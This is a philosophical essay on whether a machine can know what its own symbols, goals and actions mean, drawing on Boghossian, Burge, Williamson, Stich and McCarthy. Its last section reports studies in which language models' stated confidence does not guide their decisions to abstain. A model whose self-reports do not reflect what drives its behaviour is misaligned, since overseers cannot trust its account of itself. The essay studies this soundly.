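Inner observation fails because inspecting something reveals at most its intrinsic properties, the ones it has regardless of how it is related to other things. Boghossian considers an apparent counterexample: a dime's value depends on an economy, but we can see that a coin is a dime. He replies that we can see this only because the coin has its value stamped on it. He imagines a currency whose coins all have the same metal, size and design, but are worth five or ten cents depending on which mint made them. We could not discover the value of such a coin by looking at it, however closely.

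The 1 in R is like one of these unmarked coins. An engineer could mark it by making each sensor also send an identification code, say 17 for doors and 18 for smoke, which the machine stores in another register. The two machines would then differ internally. But Boghossian points out that we infer even an ordinary dime's value from its inscription and what we know about inscriptions. The program would likewise need to know that 17 stands for doors, which depends on the manufacturer's conventions, and a smoke sensor with the wrong code would mislead it.

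We might object that people often know a fact without knowing what makes it true. You can see that a coin is round without knowing how its molecules are arranged. Boghossian accepts this, since his principle is only that we can't discover a *relational* property by inspection alone.

Boghossian extends his argument to causal roles within the head because, as Hume observed, we can't discover what something causes just by looking at it. The argument may therefore seem to prevent the program from knowing that R holds 1, since a voltage counts as a 1 only in relation to whatever reads it. But the program doesn't have to discover the voltage's role by inspecting it, because in reading R it responds in the way that makes the voltage a 1. Nothing the program does in reading R, however, makes the sensor a door sensor.

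### Unnoticed moves

Someone who accepts that we have ordinary knowledge can answer part of Boghossian's argument by denying that knowledge requires ruling out every strange possibility. A person can know that he is holding a dime without checking for counterfeits, unless there are many counterfeits around. The Twin Earth possibility is normally too far-fetched to need ruling out.

Boghossian therefore imagines a traveller who is repeatedly moved between Earth and Twin Earth without noticing, and who stays each time until his concepts have adapted to his surroundings. The possibility that he is thinking about the other liquid is now as relevant as counterfeits are to someone in a town full of them, and reflection will not help him rule it out.

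To apply this to R, suppose a technician moves the plug between a door sensor and a smoke sensor every few months without recording the change. When the program reads a 1, it cannot rule out that the 1 comes from the smoke sensor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ted Warfield's reply that such cases show only that self-knowledge could be out of reach, not that externalism always excludes it. That reply may protect most people's knowledge of their own thoughts, but it does not protect luminosity, which is also a claim about the cases in which the technician has moved the plug.

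### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge had already proposed a solution in 1988, which Boghossian criticizes in his paper. Burge starts from thoughts like "I am thinking, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration". To think this, you have to think that writing requires concentration, so the thought makes itself true. The lecture notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) quote his view that justification here requires only thinking one's thoughts in this self-referential way.

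A thought about another thought inherits that thought's content. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", his environment makes both the thought that water is wet and his judgment about it concern H₂O. On Twin Earth, the corresponding thought and judgment both concern XYZ, and the judgment is also true. Burge adds that we can have perceptual knowledge without first knowing the conditions that make it possible, and he sees no reason to demand more of self-knowledge.

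We can program each machine to store the line "my current entry is that P", which contains the entry P itself. In the door machine the line means that the current entry is that the door is open, and in the smoke machine it means that the current entry is that there is smoke. Both lines are true. If P's meaning changes after the technician moves the plug, the line's meaning changes with it, so the line can't misdescribe the entry it contains.

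But the line is the same string of bits in both machines, and any later step that depends on it will be the same in both. The line doesn't help either program tell a door sensor from a smoke sensor. It also doesn't help a program with two sockets tell whether their entries, P and Q, differ in meaning. The program can tell that they are different symbols, but both sockets might be connected to the same door. If so, "P and not Q" is a contradiction that the program cannot detect by examining its entries. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification* mentions that an externalist must similarly deny that people can know the logical properties of their thoughts by reflection alone.

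Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens distinguish knowing a content from knowing whether two contents are the same, which they call comparative knowledge. Many externalists accept that we often lack comparative knowledge but think Burge's account still explains how we know our thoughts. On that view, the door machine could know that its entry means that the door is open, although it would have stored the same line if the entry had meant that there is smoke. This knowledge is thin, but it is more than knowledge of the symbol, because the line is about an open door in one house and about smoke in the other.

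Boghossian objects that Burge's proposal covers very little, since I can judge that I fear something without fearing it, and even "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" may be false. He also doubts that the self-verifying judgments are knowledge. The traveller will not know tomorrow whether today's thought was about water or about the liquid on Twin Earth. Boghossian argues that if the traveller forgets nothing in the meantime, he does not know today what the thought is about either.

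Suppose that the machine logs P at nine, the technician moves the plug at ten, and the program rereads the log months later. Burge thinks that memory preserves the original content, so the line still means that the door was open at nine. Peter Ludlow once held that the content of a memory changes with the environment, so the line would now mean that there was smoke at nine, which may be false. The bits are the same on both views. Anthony Brueckner questions the inference from not knowing now to not having known then, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows that she has passed a barn may lose that knowledge when she enters a county full of fake barns. Boghossian's memory argument is therefore weaker than his coin argument, which doesn't depend on what the program knows later.

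Michael McKinsey developed another objection, which grants that the self-verifying judgments are knowledge and derives an absurd conclusion. Suppose the door machine knows, just from its own line, that its entry means that the door is open, and can also work out that an entry could have this content only if the machine had some connection with a door. It could then deduce, without checking any wires, that it has such a connection.

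One reply is that reflection alone does not reveal which connections a content requires. Oscar might have acquired the concept of water in a world without water, by forming a hypothesis about H₂O. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright suggest instead that the deduction is valid but useless, because anyone who doubted its conclusion would also have to doubt the premise about her own thought. If either reply is right, Burge's account avoids the absurdity, but only because the program can't use its line to find out how it is wired.

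### A sensor that slowly fails

These arguments compare quite different environments. A content can also change by tiny steps while the symbol stays exact, and then Williamson's argument applies.

Suppose that the front door is open half the time and the sensor always writes a 1 when it is. The sensor's spring is weakening, so that it also writes a 1 in a growing share, *f*, of the moments when the door is closed. The probability that the door is open, given a 1, is

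0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*f*) = 1 / (1 + *f*)

When *f* is about 1%, this probability is 0.99. When the spring has failed completely, *f* is 100% and the probability is 0.50, so the reading adds nothing to what we knew from how often the door is open. Suppose the probability falls by 0.001 a day, taking 490 days to go from 0.99 to 0.50. R and its reader work perfectly throughout, and we consider one moment each day when R holds 1.

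The program also has a camera that shows whether the door is open, and it records this with a separate symbol, DOOR OPEN, whose meaning stays fixed. The program can use this symbol to consider whether a 1 in R means that the door is open. For now, let us adopt a simple theory: the 1 means this as long as the door is open at least 90% of the times that R holds 1.

BEG and END are then true, because on day 0 the 1 means that the door is open, and on day 490 it no longer does. The last day it has this meaning is day 90, when the probability is 0.900. If the program knows on day 90 that the 1 has this meaning, as LUM requires, then MAR implies that the 1 still has it on day 91, when the probability is 0.899.

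MAR is plausible here because the program's evidence about the sensor is inexact. Reading R more carefully does not help, since R holds a 1 on both days. The program can check its readings against the camera, but with 1,000 checks a day, its estimate of the probability will typically be wrong by about 0.01, which is ten days' drift. So on day 91 it could easily get the same record as on day 90 and form the same belief, which would then be false. This makes the belief unsafe on day 90. Reducing the typical error to 0.001 would take about 90,000 checks, and a belief on the last day could still easily have been wrong. The same was true of the condition that the voltage was above 0.60 V, where the program's response did not determine the boundary.

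If cases up to ten days apart count as similar, a belief based on such checks is unsafe from day 81 to day 90. On those days the 1 means that the door is open, but the program is not in a position to know this, even though it has read the symbol correctly every time.

### How the result depends on the theory of content

The 90% threshold is arbitrary. Other theories put the boundary elsewhere, or nowhere in this series:

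| What makes the 1 mean that the door is open | When does it stop meaning this? | Does the argument apply to the 490 days? |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open at least 90% of the times that R holds 1 | After day 90 | Yes |
| The door is open every time R holds 1 | Before day 0 | No, because BEG is false |
| Someone designed the sensor to detect open doors | It doesn't | No, because END is false |
| The program treats the 1 as a sign of an open door | When the program stops doing so | Not if it stops abruptly |

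Dretske held that a signal carries information only if the probability is 1. By that standard, during our 490 days the symbol 1 never carries the information that the door is open. But we can start the series earlier, with a perfect sensor. A day later the probability is 0.999, and 1,000 checks still have a 37% chance of revealing no mistake. So even a record without mistakes does not put the program in a position to know that its sensor is perfect.

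On the theory about design, the broken sensor on day 490 is still for detecting open doors, so its 1s keep their meaning despite the gradual wear, though half of them are now false. The example of the two machines still refutes luminosity, because it doesn't depend on gradual change. The door machine cannot tell from R that anybody designed its sensor for doors. A function can also change gradually. Suppose the owners start using the 1 to decide when to turn up the heating, and over hundreds of software updates the engineers keep the sensor less for security and more to detect draughts. At some update its function changes, and it is hard to believe the program would always know which one.

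The last theory matches belief and meaning too closely for the argument to work, as happened when the boundary of a voltage condition was the reader's own switching point. It also means that the machine could no longer be wrong about what its symbol means. If both programs treated the 1 as a sign of an open door, the smoke machine's 1 would mean that its door was open, and that 1 would be false whenever smoke from burning food triggered it while the door was closed.

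Suppose instead that the program ignores the camera and stores a self-description of Burge's kind, "this 1 means that P", where P is itself part of the line. On day 90, P means that the door is open. On day 91 it no longer means this, either on its own or within the line. The line is not a false belief on either day, so no nearby error makes the day 90 belief unsafe. Duncan's woman is in a similar position, since she loses the concept F when her feeling changes. If P has no meaning at all on day 91, the line is untrue without being false, and Srinivasan and Vogel disagree about whether such a case prevents knowledge in nearby ones.

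So the condition that the 1 means the door is open may be luminous under one of Williamson's guises and not under another. When the line contains P, the program might always be in a position to know that the condition obtains. But it would write the same line on all 491 days, so it can discover that the meaning has changed only by using DOOR OPEN or some other independent way of thinking about the door. Williamson's argument applies to what it learns that way.

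### When two words mean the same

If we treat P and DOOR OPEN as two words, they are synonyms on day 0 but not on day 490. The failing sensor is therefore also an example of the synonyms with gradually diverging meanings that Williamson used against Dummett's principle that meaning is transparent.

For Williamson, discriminating between two things in some respect means coming to know that they differ in that respect. The camera confirms about 990 of every 1,000 readings at the start but only about 500 at the end, so the program can easily discriminate between the start and the end. It can't discriminate between neighbouring days, and it may not identify any moment as the one when P stopped meaning the same as DOOR OPEN.

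Externalism gives a separate reason to doubt that sameness of meaning is luminous, one that doesn't depend on gradual change. Suppose a woman learns "endive" from an American cookbook and "chicory" from a greengrocer in London. She may use each word competently and defer to the people around her about which plant it names. If the two words name the same plant, she may be unable to discover this by reflection.

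Dummett could reply that she does not fully understand the words, or that a machine like ours attaches no meaning to its symbols. His principle would then apply only to people who fully understand what they say. But if fully understanding two words includes being able to tell whether they are synonyms, the principle becomes true by definition, and few speakers will fully understand many of their words by that standard.

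### Privileged access without luminosity

Even if content is not luminous, we may have a better way of knowing our own minds than anyone else has. Merlo's *Privileged access without luminosity* separates two parts of this idea. *Authority* means our beliefs about our own mental states are sound in normal circumstances. *Availability* means the states themselves are open to us.

Williamson's argument does not threaten authority, because the woman on the cold morning can suspend judgment when she is not sure whether she feels cold. She may be ignorant for a time without ever having a false belief about it. Our program could likewise form no belief when its checks give an estimate close to 0.90.

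The argument threatens availability if availability means that some particular conditions are knowable whenever they obtain. Merlo proposes a more flexible version, on which what we can know varies from case to case but always covers every aspect of our mental life well enough. A weather station may be unable to establish that the wind speed is exactly 12.43 miles per hour, but it can establish that the speed is between 12.3 and 12.5, which is enough to keep the wind from being hidden. Similarly, when the woman is not in a position to know that she feels cold, she may still know that she feels barely cold. Merlo argues only that Williamson's argument leaves room for such access, not that we have it.

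This seems a reasonable reply for feelings, and it also applies to part of the sensor example. On day 90 the program may not know that the 1 means that the door is open, but it can know that the door is open roughly nine times out of ten when R holds 1, which is enough for most purposes.

It is not privileged, though, because the program got the answer from its camera and records, and a visitor with the same records could get it too. Philosophers sometimes distinguish *peculiar* access, a special way of finding something out, from *privileged* access, which puts one in a better position than others to know it. Reading R might give the program both kinds of access to the symbol, but the person who plugged in the sensor usually knows more about that sensor than the program does.

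Merlo's approach has more trouble with the two machines we began with. The woman's ignorance of her feelings is limited to borderline cases, and so is the program's ignorance of whether its sensor passes the 90% mark. But a door sensor in perfect condition is as clear a case of a door sensor as there could be, and a program that has only R to go on still doesn't know what its 1 means. It can't give even a rough answer about doors, because everything it can read would be the same if the 1 meant smoke.

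## What a known symbol contributes to reasoning about beliefs, goals and action

A program can use a symbol correctly without knowing what it means. A lift's controller can stop at the third floor whenever a certain bit is 1, whether or not it knows that someone pressed a button. So even if a program always knows what its register holds, it may be able to answer very few questions from that knowledge alone. In that case, the register may be just one of Williamson's curiosities.

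### Questions that symbols answer

Programs that share a file often use a lock flag, a bit that one program sets to 1 while it writes so that the others wait. To check a copied file, a program can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents, and compare it with the original's. Programs also choose between branches, or sets of instructions, according to whether a register holds 1. For each of these tasks the program needs only the right symbols, but a closely related question needs more:

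| Question the symbols answer | Question that needs a further premise | How the further premise can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lock flag set? | Is another program writing to the file? | The other program crashed without clearing the flag |
| Do the checksums match? | Is the copy undamaged? | The damage happened to leave the checksum the same |
| Which branch comes next? | What goal does that branch serve? | The same branch serves different goals in different versions |

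The further premise may be very reliable. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so only about one in 65,536 randomly scrambled copies will have the same checksum as the original. But a program that infers from a match that the copy is undamaged relies on the fact that damaged copies rarely match, as well as on the two checksums.

The rule "jump when the register holds 1" links one symbol to another, and a voltage counts as a 1 because of such links. A bridge premise links a symbol to something other than a symbol, such as a belief, a goal or an action.

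### A goal inferred from a register

Suppose a household robot is trying to work out whether it pursues G, the goal of keeping the house warm overnight. It has a register, *r*, and reasons as follows:

1. Register *r* holds 1.
2. When *r* holds 1, I pursue G.
3. So I pursue G.

The robot knows the first premise by reading *r*. The second is a bridge premise. The manufacturer has sold 100 of these robots, and *r* holds 1 in all of them. In 90, the planner, the program that chooses the robot's actions, treats a 1 in *r* as a request for warmth. The other ten have an older planner, which ignores *r* and saves energy. All 100 robots read *r* correctly and conclude that they pursue G, but the ten with the older planner are wrong.

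A better reader would not prevent these ten errors, because the readings were already correct. To see how little reading can contribute, suppose that the reader sometimes fails, and let *a* be the share of its 1s that are correct. If the bridge premise holds 90% of the time when *r* does hold 1, and no robot pursues G when *r* holds 0, then

share of correct conclusions = 0.9 × *a*

When *a* is 90%, 81% of the conclusions are correct. Raising *a* to 99% increases this to 89.1%, and raising it to 99.9% gives 89.9%. Even perfect reading would give only 90%.

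Reading *r* again does not help, since *r* holds 1 whichever planner the robot has. The robot needs to read something that differs between the two kinds of robot, such as the planner's version number. Or it could watch what it does. Suppose that on a cold evening, robots that pursue G turn on the heating 95% of the time and the others 20% of the time. If a robot finds that it has turned on the heating, the probability that it pursues G rises from 90% to

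(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 98%

The robot's owner can also see that the heating is on and could do the same calculation.

The 90 robots that reach a true conclusion may not know that it is true. If the factory workers installed whichever planner was nearest, each robot could easily have had the old planner and reached the same conclusion falsely, so none of the conclusions is safe. If the old planner went only into an early model for another country, the bridge premise is still 90% reliable, but the errors may be remote enough for the 90 robots to know their goal.

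### Whether psychology needs content

The robot would not need the bridge premise if symbols alone were enough to explain and predict what it does. The philosopher Stephen Stich defended a similar view about people in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). According to his syntactic theory of mind, psychologists should map the states that cause behaviour onto sentence-like objects, and use the form of those objects to explain how the states interact. For example, someone who has belief-like states mapped to "if A then B" and to "A" will tend to acquire one mapped to "B". This generalization does not mention what A and B mean, and would hold even if they meant nothing.

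In one argument, Stich imagines replacing you with an exact physical copy. The copy would behave as you would have in the same surroundings, but it has never met your friends, so its thoughts may not be about them. Stich concludes that psychology should ignore such differences in content, because they make no difference to the behaviour it has to explain. The door machine and the smoke machine are a simple example, since they go through the same later symbols when given the same bits, although their entries seem to mean different things.

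Stich also describes Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss. She would still say "McKinley was assassinated", but she no longer knew who McKinley was or whether he was dead. It is hard to say whether she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Without settling that question, a syntactic theory can describe the state that made her say it and the inferences she could no longer draw from it. Stich thought that we ascribe content to other people's states by comparing them with our own, so the method works badly for young children and people with very unusual minds. If he is right, it will probably work badly for many machines too.

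Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn agree with Stich that mental processes respond to the form of a representation and not directly to its meaning, but they argue that some generalizations about behaviour appear only when we describe states by their content. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn imagines a pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We can be almost certain that he will dial another 1, because he believes there has been an accident, wants to get help and knows the emergency number. He would probably have done the same if he had only heard the crash, or if a passer-by had told him about it, though these events have little in common physically. He might also have shouted to a neighbour instead of telephoning. If we describe only stimuli and movements, we miss what these cases share.

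A defender of Stich can answer that sight, sound and testimony all produce the same inner sentence in the pedestrian, and that a syntactic generalization can refer to that sentence. This is a good answer for a single person, but if someone else's brain encodes the accident differently, a syntactic theory needs another generalization for her. "People who believe there has been an accident tend to seek help" covers both people. So the dispute depends partly on how similarly different people's brains encode the same belief.

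A machine predicting itself deals with only one code. To predict whether it will send command 7 tonight, the robot can run a copy of its program on a copy of its memory, with a guess about tonight's inputs. The robot doesn't need to know that command 7 turns on the heating or that it pursues G, so Stich seems right for this purpose.

But suppose the next software update moves the request for warmth to a different register and swaps the two bits. The rule "when *r* holds 1, I send command 7 on cold evenings" is then false, but "when I aim to keep the house warm, I turn on the heating on cold evenings" is still true. A robot that wants to predict its later versions, or to explain itself to an owner who has never heard of *r*, therefore has reason to describe itself by content, as Fodor and Pylyshyn recommend. But to apply the second rule, it needs a bridge premise stating which symbol now expresses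 the aim.

### Programs that observe their own goals

McCarthy (1995) proposes in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* that a program is conscious of itself if it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. A robot would need such facts to do ordinary tasks. For example, it will often have to conclude that its memory does not settle a question and that it must look elsewhere.

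In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) argues that programs could be far more self-aware than people, because we can let a program read every part of the machine's state. But he also thinks we cannot express what a robot knows about its situation in terms of its basic machine states. People can observe their intentions but not their neurons, and an intention to retire to Florida can last for years while the neurons keep changing. He therefore recommends giving robots lasting structures that they can observe and that we can appropriately call hopes or intentions.

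Symbols are enough for some of the self-observation that McCarthy describes. In one example, a reasoning program monitors a theorem-proving program and restarts it if too many of its results are redundant. If "redundant" just means repeated, the monitor only has to compare strings of symbols. McCarthy would also like a theorem prover to detect that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent lemmas. This is harder, since equivalent lemmas can look different and the program also has to identify what is slowing it down.

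McCarthy's *Notes on mental situation calculus* (1985) lists *goal(p)*, *believes(p)* and *db(p)* as separate features of a mental situation. If *db(p)* means that the sentence *p* is in the machine's database, as the abbreviation suggests, the list allows for a machine that stores a sentence without believing it. A machine could also store a goal that its planner does not use, so reading the goals that programmers write explicitly into a program reveals what it pursues only if the planner acts on them.

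One of the formulas in the 2004 notes is close to a claim of luminosity. Slightly simplified, it is:

Knows(Machine, for every situation *s*: LowBattery(*s*) → Aware(LowBattery(*s*)))

One formula describes a machine that knows it will be aware of a low battery whenever its battery is low. Another describes a machine that knows its battery could run low without its noticing, for instance because it has a faulty sensor. McCarthy sees little use in a machine being aware of its own awareness, but expects it to benefit from knowing in advance which events it would notice. If the first machine is not aware of a low battery, it can infer that its battery is not low.

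But batteries run down gradually. If "low" means below a fixed charge, such as 20%, Williamson's argument applies as it did to the threshold of 0.60 volts. There will be charges just below 20% at which the battery is low but the robot does not know it. If awareness requires knowledge, the formula is then false, so the robot cannot know it. If "low" means whatever charge triggers the robot's sensor, the formula can be true, but the robot needs a bridge premise to infer how much longer it can run.

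### What a log supports

The robot might look for evidence of its goals in a log of its inputs and actions. Some epistemologists, including Smithies, hold that all evidence is transparent, meaning that we are always in a position to know what our evidence is. As we saw, Williamson's argument threatens this view.

Smithies responds by separating two senses of "in a position to know". In the *epistemic* sense, one has sufficient justification and meets the other requirements that do not depend on one's skill at forming beliefs. In the *doxastic* sense, one can also use that position to form a belief that is knowledge. Suppose a woman's experience represents an exact shade, red-48, but she could easily mistake it for red-47. On Smithies's view, she may be in an epistemic position, but not a doxastic one, to know that her experience represents red-48. Williamson's argument might then show that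 no evidence is transparent in the doxastic sense, but not that none is in the epistemic sense.

The entries in a log may be transparent in both senses. A program can tell 48 ones from 47, and can check whether any particular entry is there. But the facts that the entries are evidence for may not be transparent. Smithies argues that the causal conditions for states such as seeing are not transparent, because something could undermine them without our being able to detect it. Likewise, a program can know that its log has a 1 at nine o'clock without being in a position to know that an open door caused it.

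The program may also be unable to tell how strongly the log supports a conclusion. When the robot found that it had turned on the heating, the probability that it pursued G was 98%, because 90% of the robots had the new planner. If only half had it, the same log would make the probability 83%. A robot that doesn't know how common the new planner is can't tell which figure is right, even if it knows every entry in its log.

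Smithies could reply that the log is then only part of the relevant evidence, and that what the robot's total evidence supports is always available to it. In his view, we have justification for a belief if and only if we have justification for thinking that we could, in the epistemic sense, know it to be true. The robot might still lack the time or skill to work out what its evidence supports, but that would be a doxastic limitation.

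Other epistemologists think that evidence can mislead someone about what it supports. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly infers from a library's source code that attackers can exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns, mistakenly in this case, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion. Agolli calls this agent *epistemically akratic* because it holds a belief while also believing that its evidence does not justify that belief.

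On what Agolli calls defeat views, the warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent should give up the conclusion. On the right-reason view, the agent should give up its mistaken judgment about its reasoning. On level-splitting views, the source code can still justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the judgment that the conclusion is unjustified. If a level-splitting view is correct, an agent with perfect access to both could still be reasonably mistaken about what they support together.

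### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it. If you asked a man why he was sawing a plank, it would be strange for him to reply that he hadn't known he was. Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, uses Williamson's argument against this principle. In his example, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from a river that is clean at noon but gradually becomes filthy by midnight. Sisyphus mops the whole time and concentrates on what he is doing. At noon he is cleaning the floors and knows it, but by midnight he is making them dirtier.

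The example of Sisyphus's day has the same structure as the cold morning example. If Anscombe's principle and a margin for error both held, Sisyphus would still be cleaning the floors at midnight. Piñeros Glasscock rejects Anscombe's principle and keeps the margin for error. Beddor and Pavese respond in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity* by defending a version of the knowledge requirement that does not imply luminosity.

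Some philosophers defend the luminosity of feelings by saying that a feeling is part of the belief about it. This reply is hard to extend to cleaning, because whether Sisyphus is cleaning the floors depends on the water as well as on his mind. Piñeros Glasscock adapts an example of Anscombe's, in which a director runs a building project by giving orders from a distance and receives no reports. The director happens to be instructing a skilled and obedient electrician, so he has true beliefs about what is happening. But all the other workers are disobedient or incompetent, so he could easily have been wrong, and Piñeros Glasscock concludes that the director doesn't know what is happening.

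A robot that can read its own commands but not observe their effects is in much the same position as the director. Suppose a bit is 1 while the robot runs its door-closing routine, and the motor's belt slowly wears until it slips. The robot may know throughout that the bit is 1, but it will not always know whether it is closing the door.

Perhaps we at least know what we are *trying* to do. Antonia Peacocke, in the Blog of the APA's *Comment on “Action and Luminosity”*, suggests that if you believe you are trying to do something, you are. If so, no such belief could be false in a nearby case. Piñeros Glasscock replies on the same page that these beliefs can be false. A man might think he was trying to help a friend and realize later, perhaps through psychoanalysis, that he was trying to hurt him. Piñeros Glasscock adds that trying requires some commitment, which can fade gradually. In his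 paper, an exhausted woman lies in bed and keeps moving her finger until she falls asleep. At some point she stops trying to move it and only has a passing wish to, and near that point she may not know whether she is trying or only wishing.

This argument assumes that commitment comes in degrees, which may not be true of a robot. If one bit alone determines whether the door routine runs, the robot's commitment can't fade. But Piñeros Glasscock also holds that if you are trying to do something, you must be disposed to do it when you have the ability and opportunity. Suppose the bit stays at 1 while the robot gives the door routine less and less processing time, until the routine never runs even though the motor works and the doorway is clear. By this standard, the robot has stopped trying to close the door, although the bit has not changed.

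### Stated confidence and decisions to abstain

"When I say that I am unsure, I hold back" is also a bridge premise. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something like it on ten language models from 2025, including several small ones. Agolli cites their finding, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, that the confidence models express in words does not guide their decisions to abstain, even when the penalties for errors make abstaining the best choice.

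A model scored 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, and also had to state its confidence. If its confidence is *c*, it can expect to score *c* − (1 − *c*)λ by answering, so it should answer only if

*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, this means being at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. Wang and colleagues told the models the penalty but not the formula. The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects, and the models answered 128 of them at each penalty. The table shows five of the ten models, with results averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

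| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the formula | Actual score | Score if it had followed the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The models answered nearly every question, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. All ten would have done better by following the formula, and better still by abstaining every time, which scores 0. Their stated confidence was too high, and they did not act on it even when it was low. So although a model could read the figure it had just written, it could not infer from a low figure that it would abstain.

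Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions might fit some internal probability better than the one it states. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found evidence of such an internal signal. They asked four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, then repeated them with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, more often when it had originally given its chosen answer a low probability. The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B, using patterns taken from questions on which it had been more or less confident. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence.

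Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in words, and these statements helped to predict abstention in all four models. This seems to conflict with the finding that Agolli cites, but the instructions differed. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", or gave them an exact threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues left models to work out a threshold from the penalty. A statement can also predict a decision without guiding it, if the same internal state produces both. The experiment on Gemma changed the internal state, so it does not show that the words had any effect.

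The results also depended on how the instruction was worded. When Kumaran and colleagues first told Gemma to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. So "when my confidence is below the threshold, I abstain" described Gemma's behaviour much more accurately under one wording than under another with the same meaning.

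Agolli uses these and similar findings to argue that when an AI agent decides which conclusions to keep, it may rely on an internal signal that is unavailable when it assesses its own reasoning. Agolli accepts that nobody has yet shown this of any current system, but works through an invented example with 1,000 conclusions that an evaluator has warned the agent about. The agent's self-assessment is right about 920 of them. The agent keeps 101 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, and 57 of these rest on sound reasoning. An agent that knew only that its self-assessment was 92% reliable might drop all 101, and most of those decisions would be wrong.
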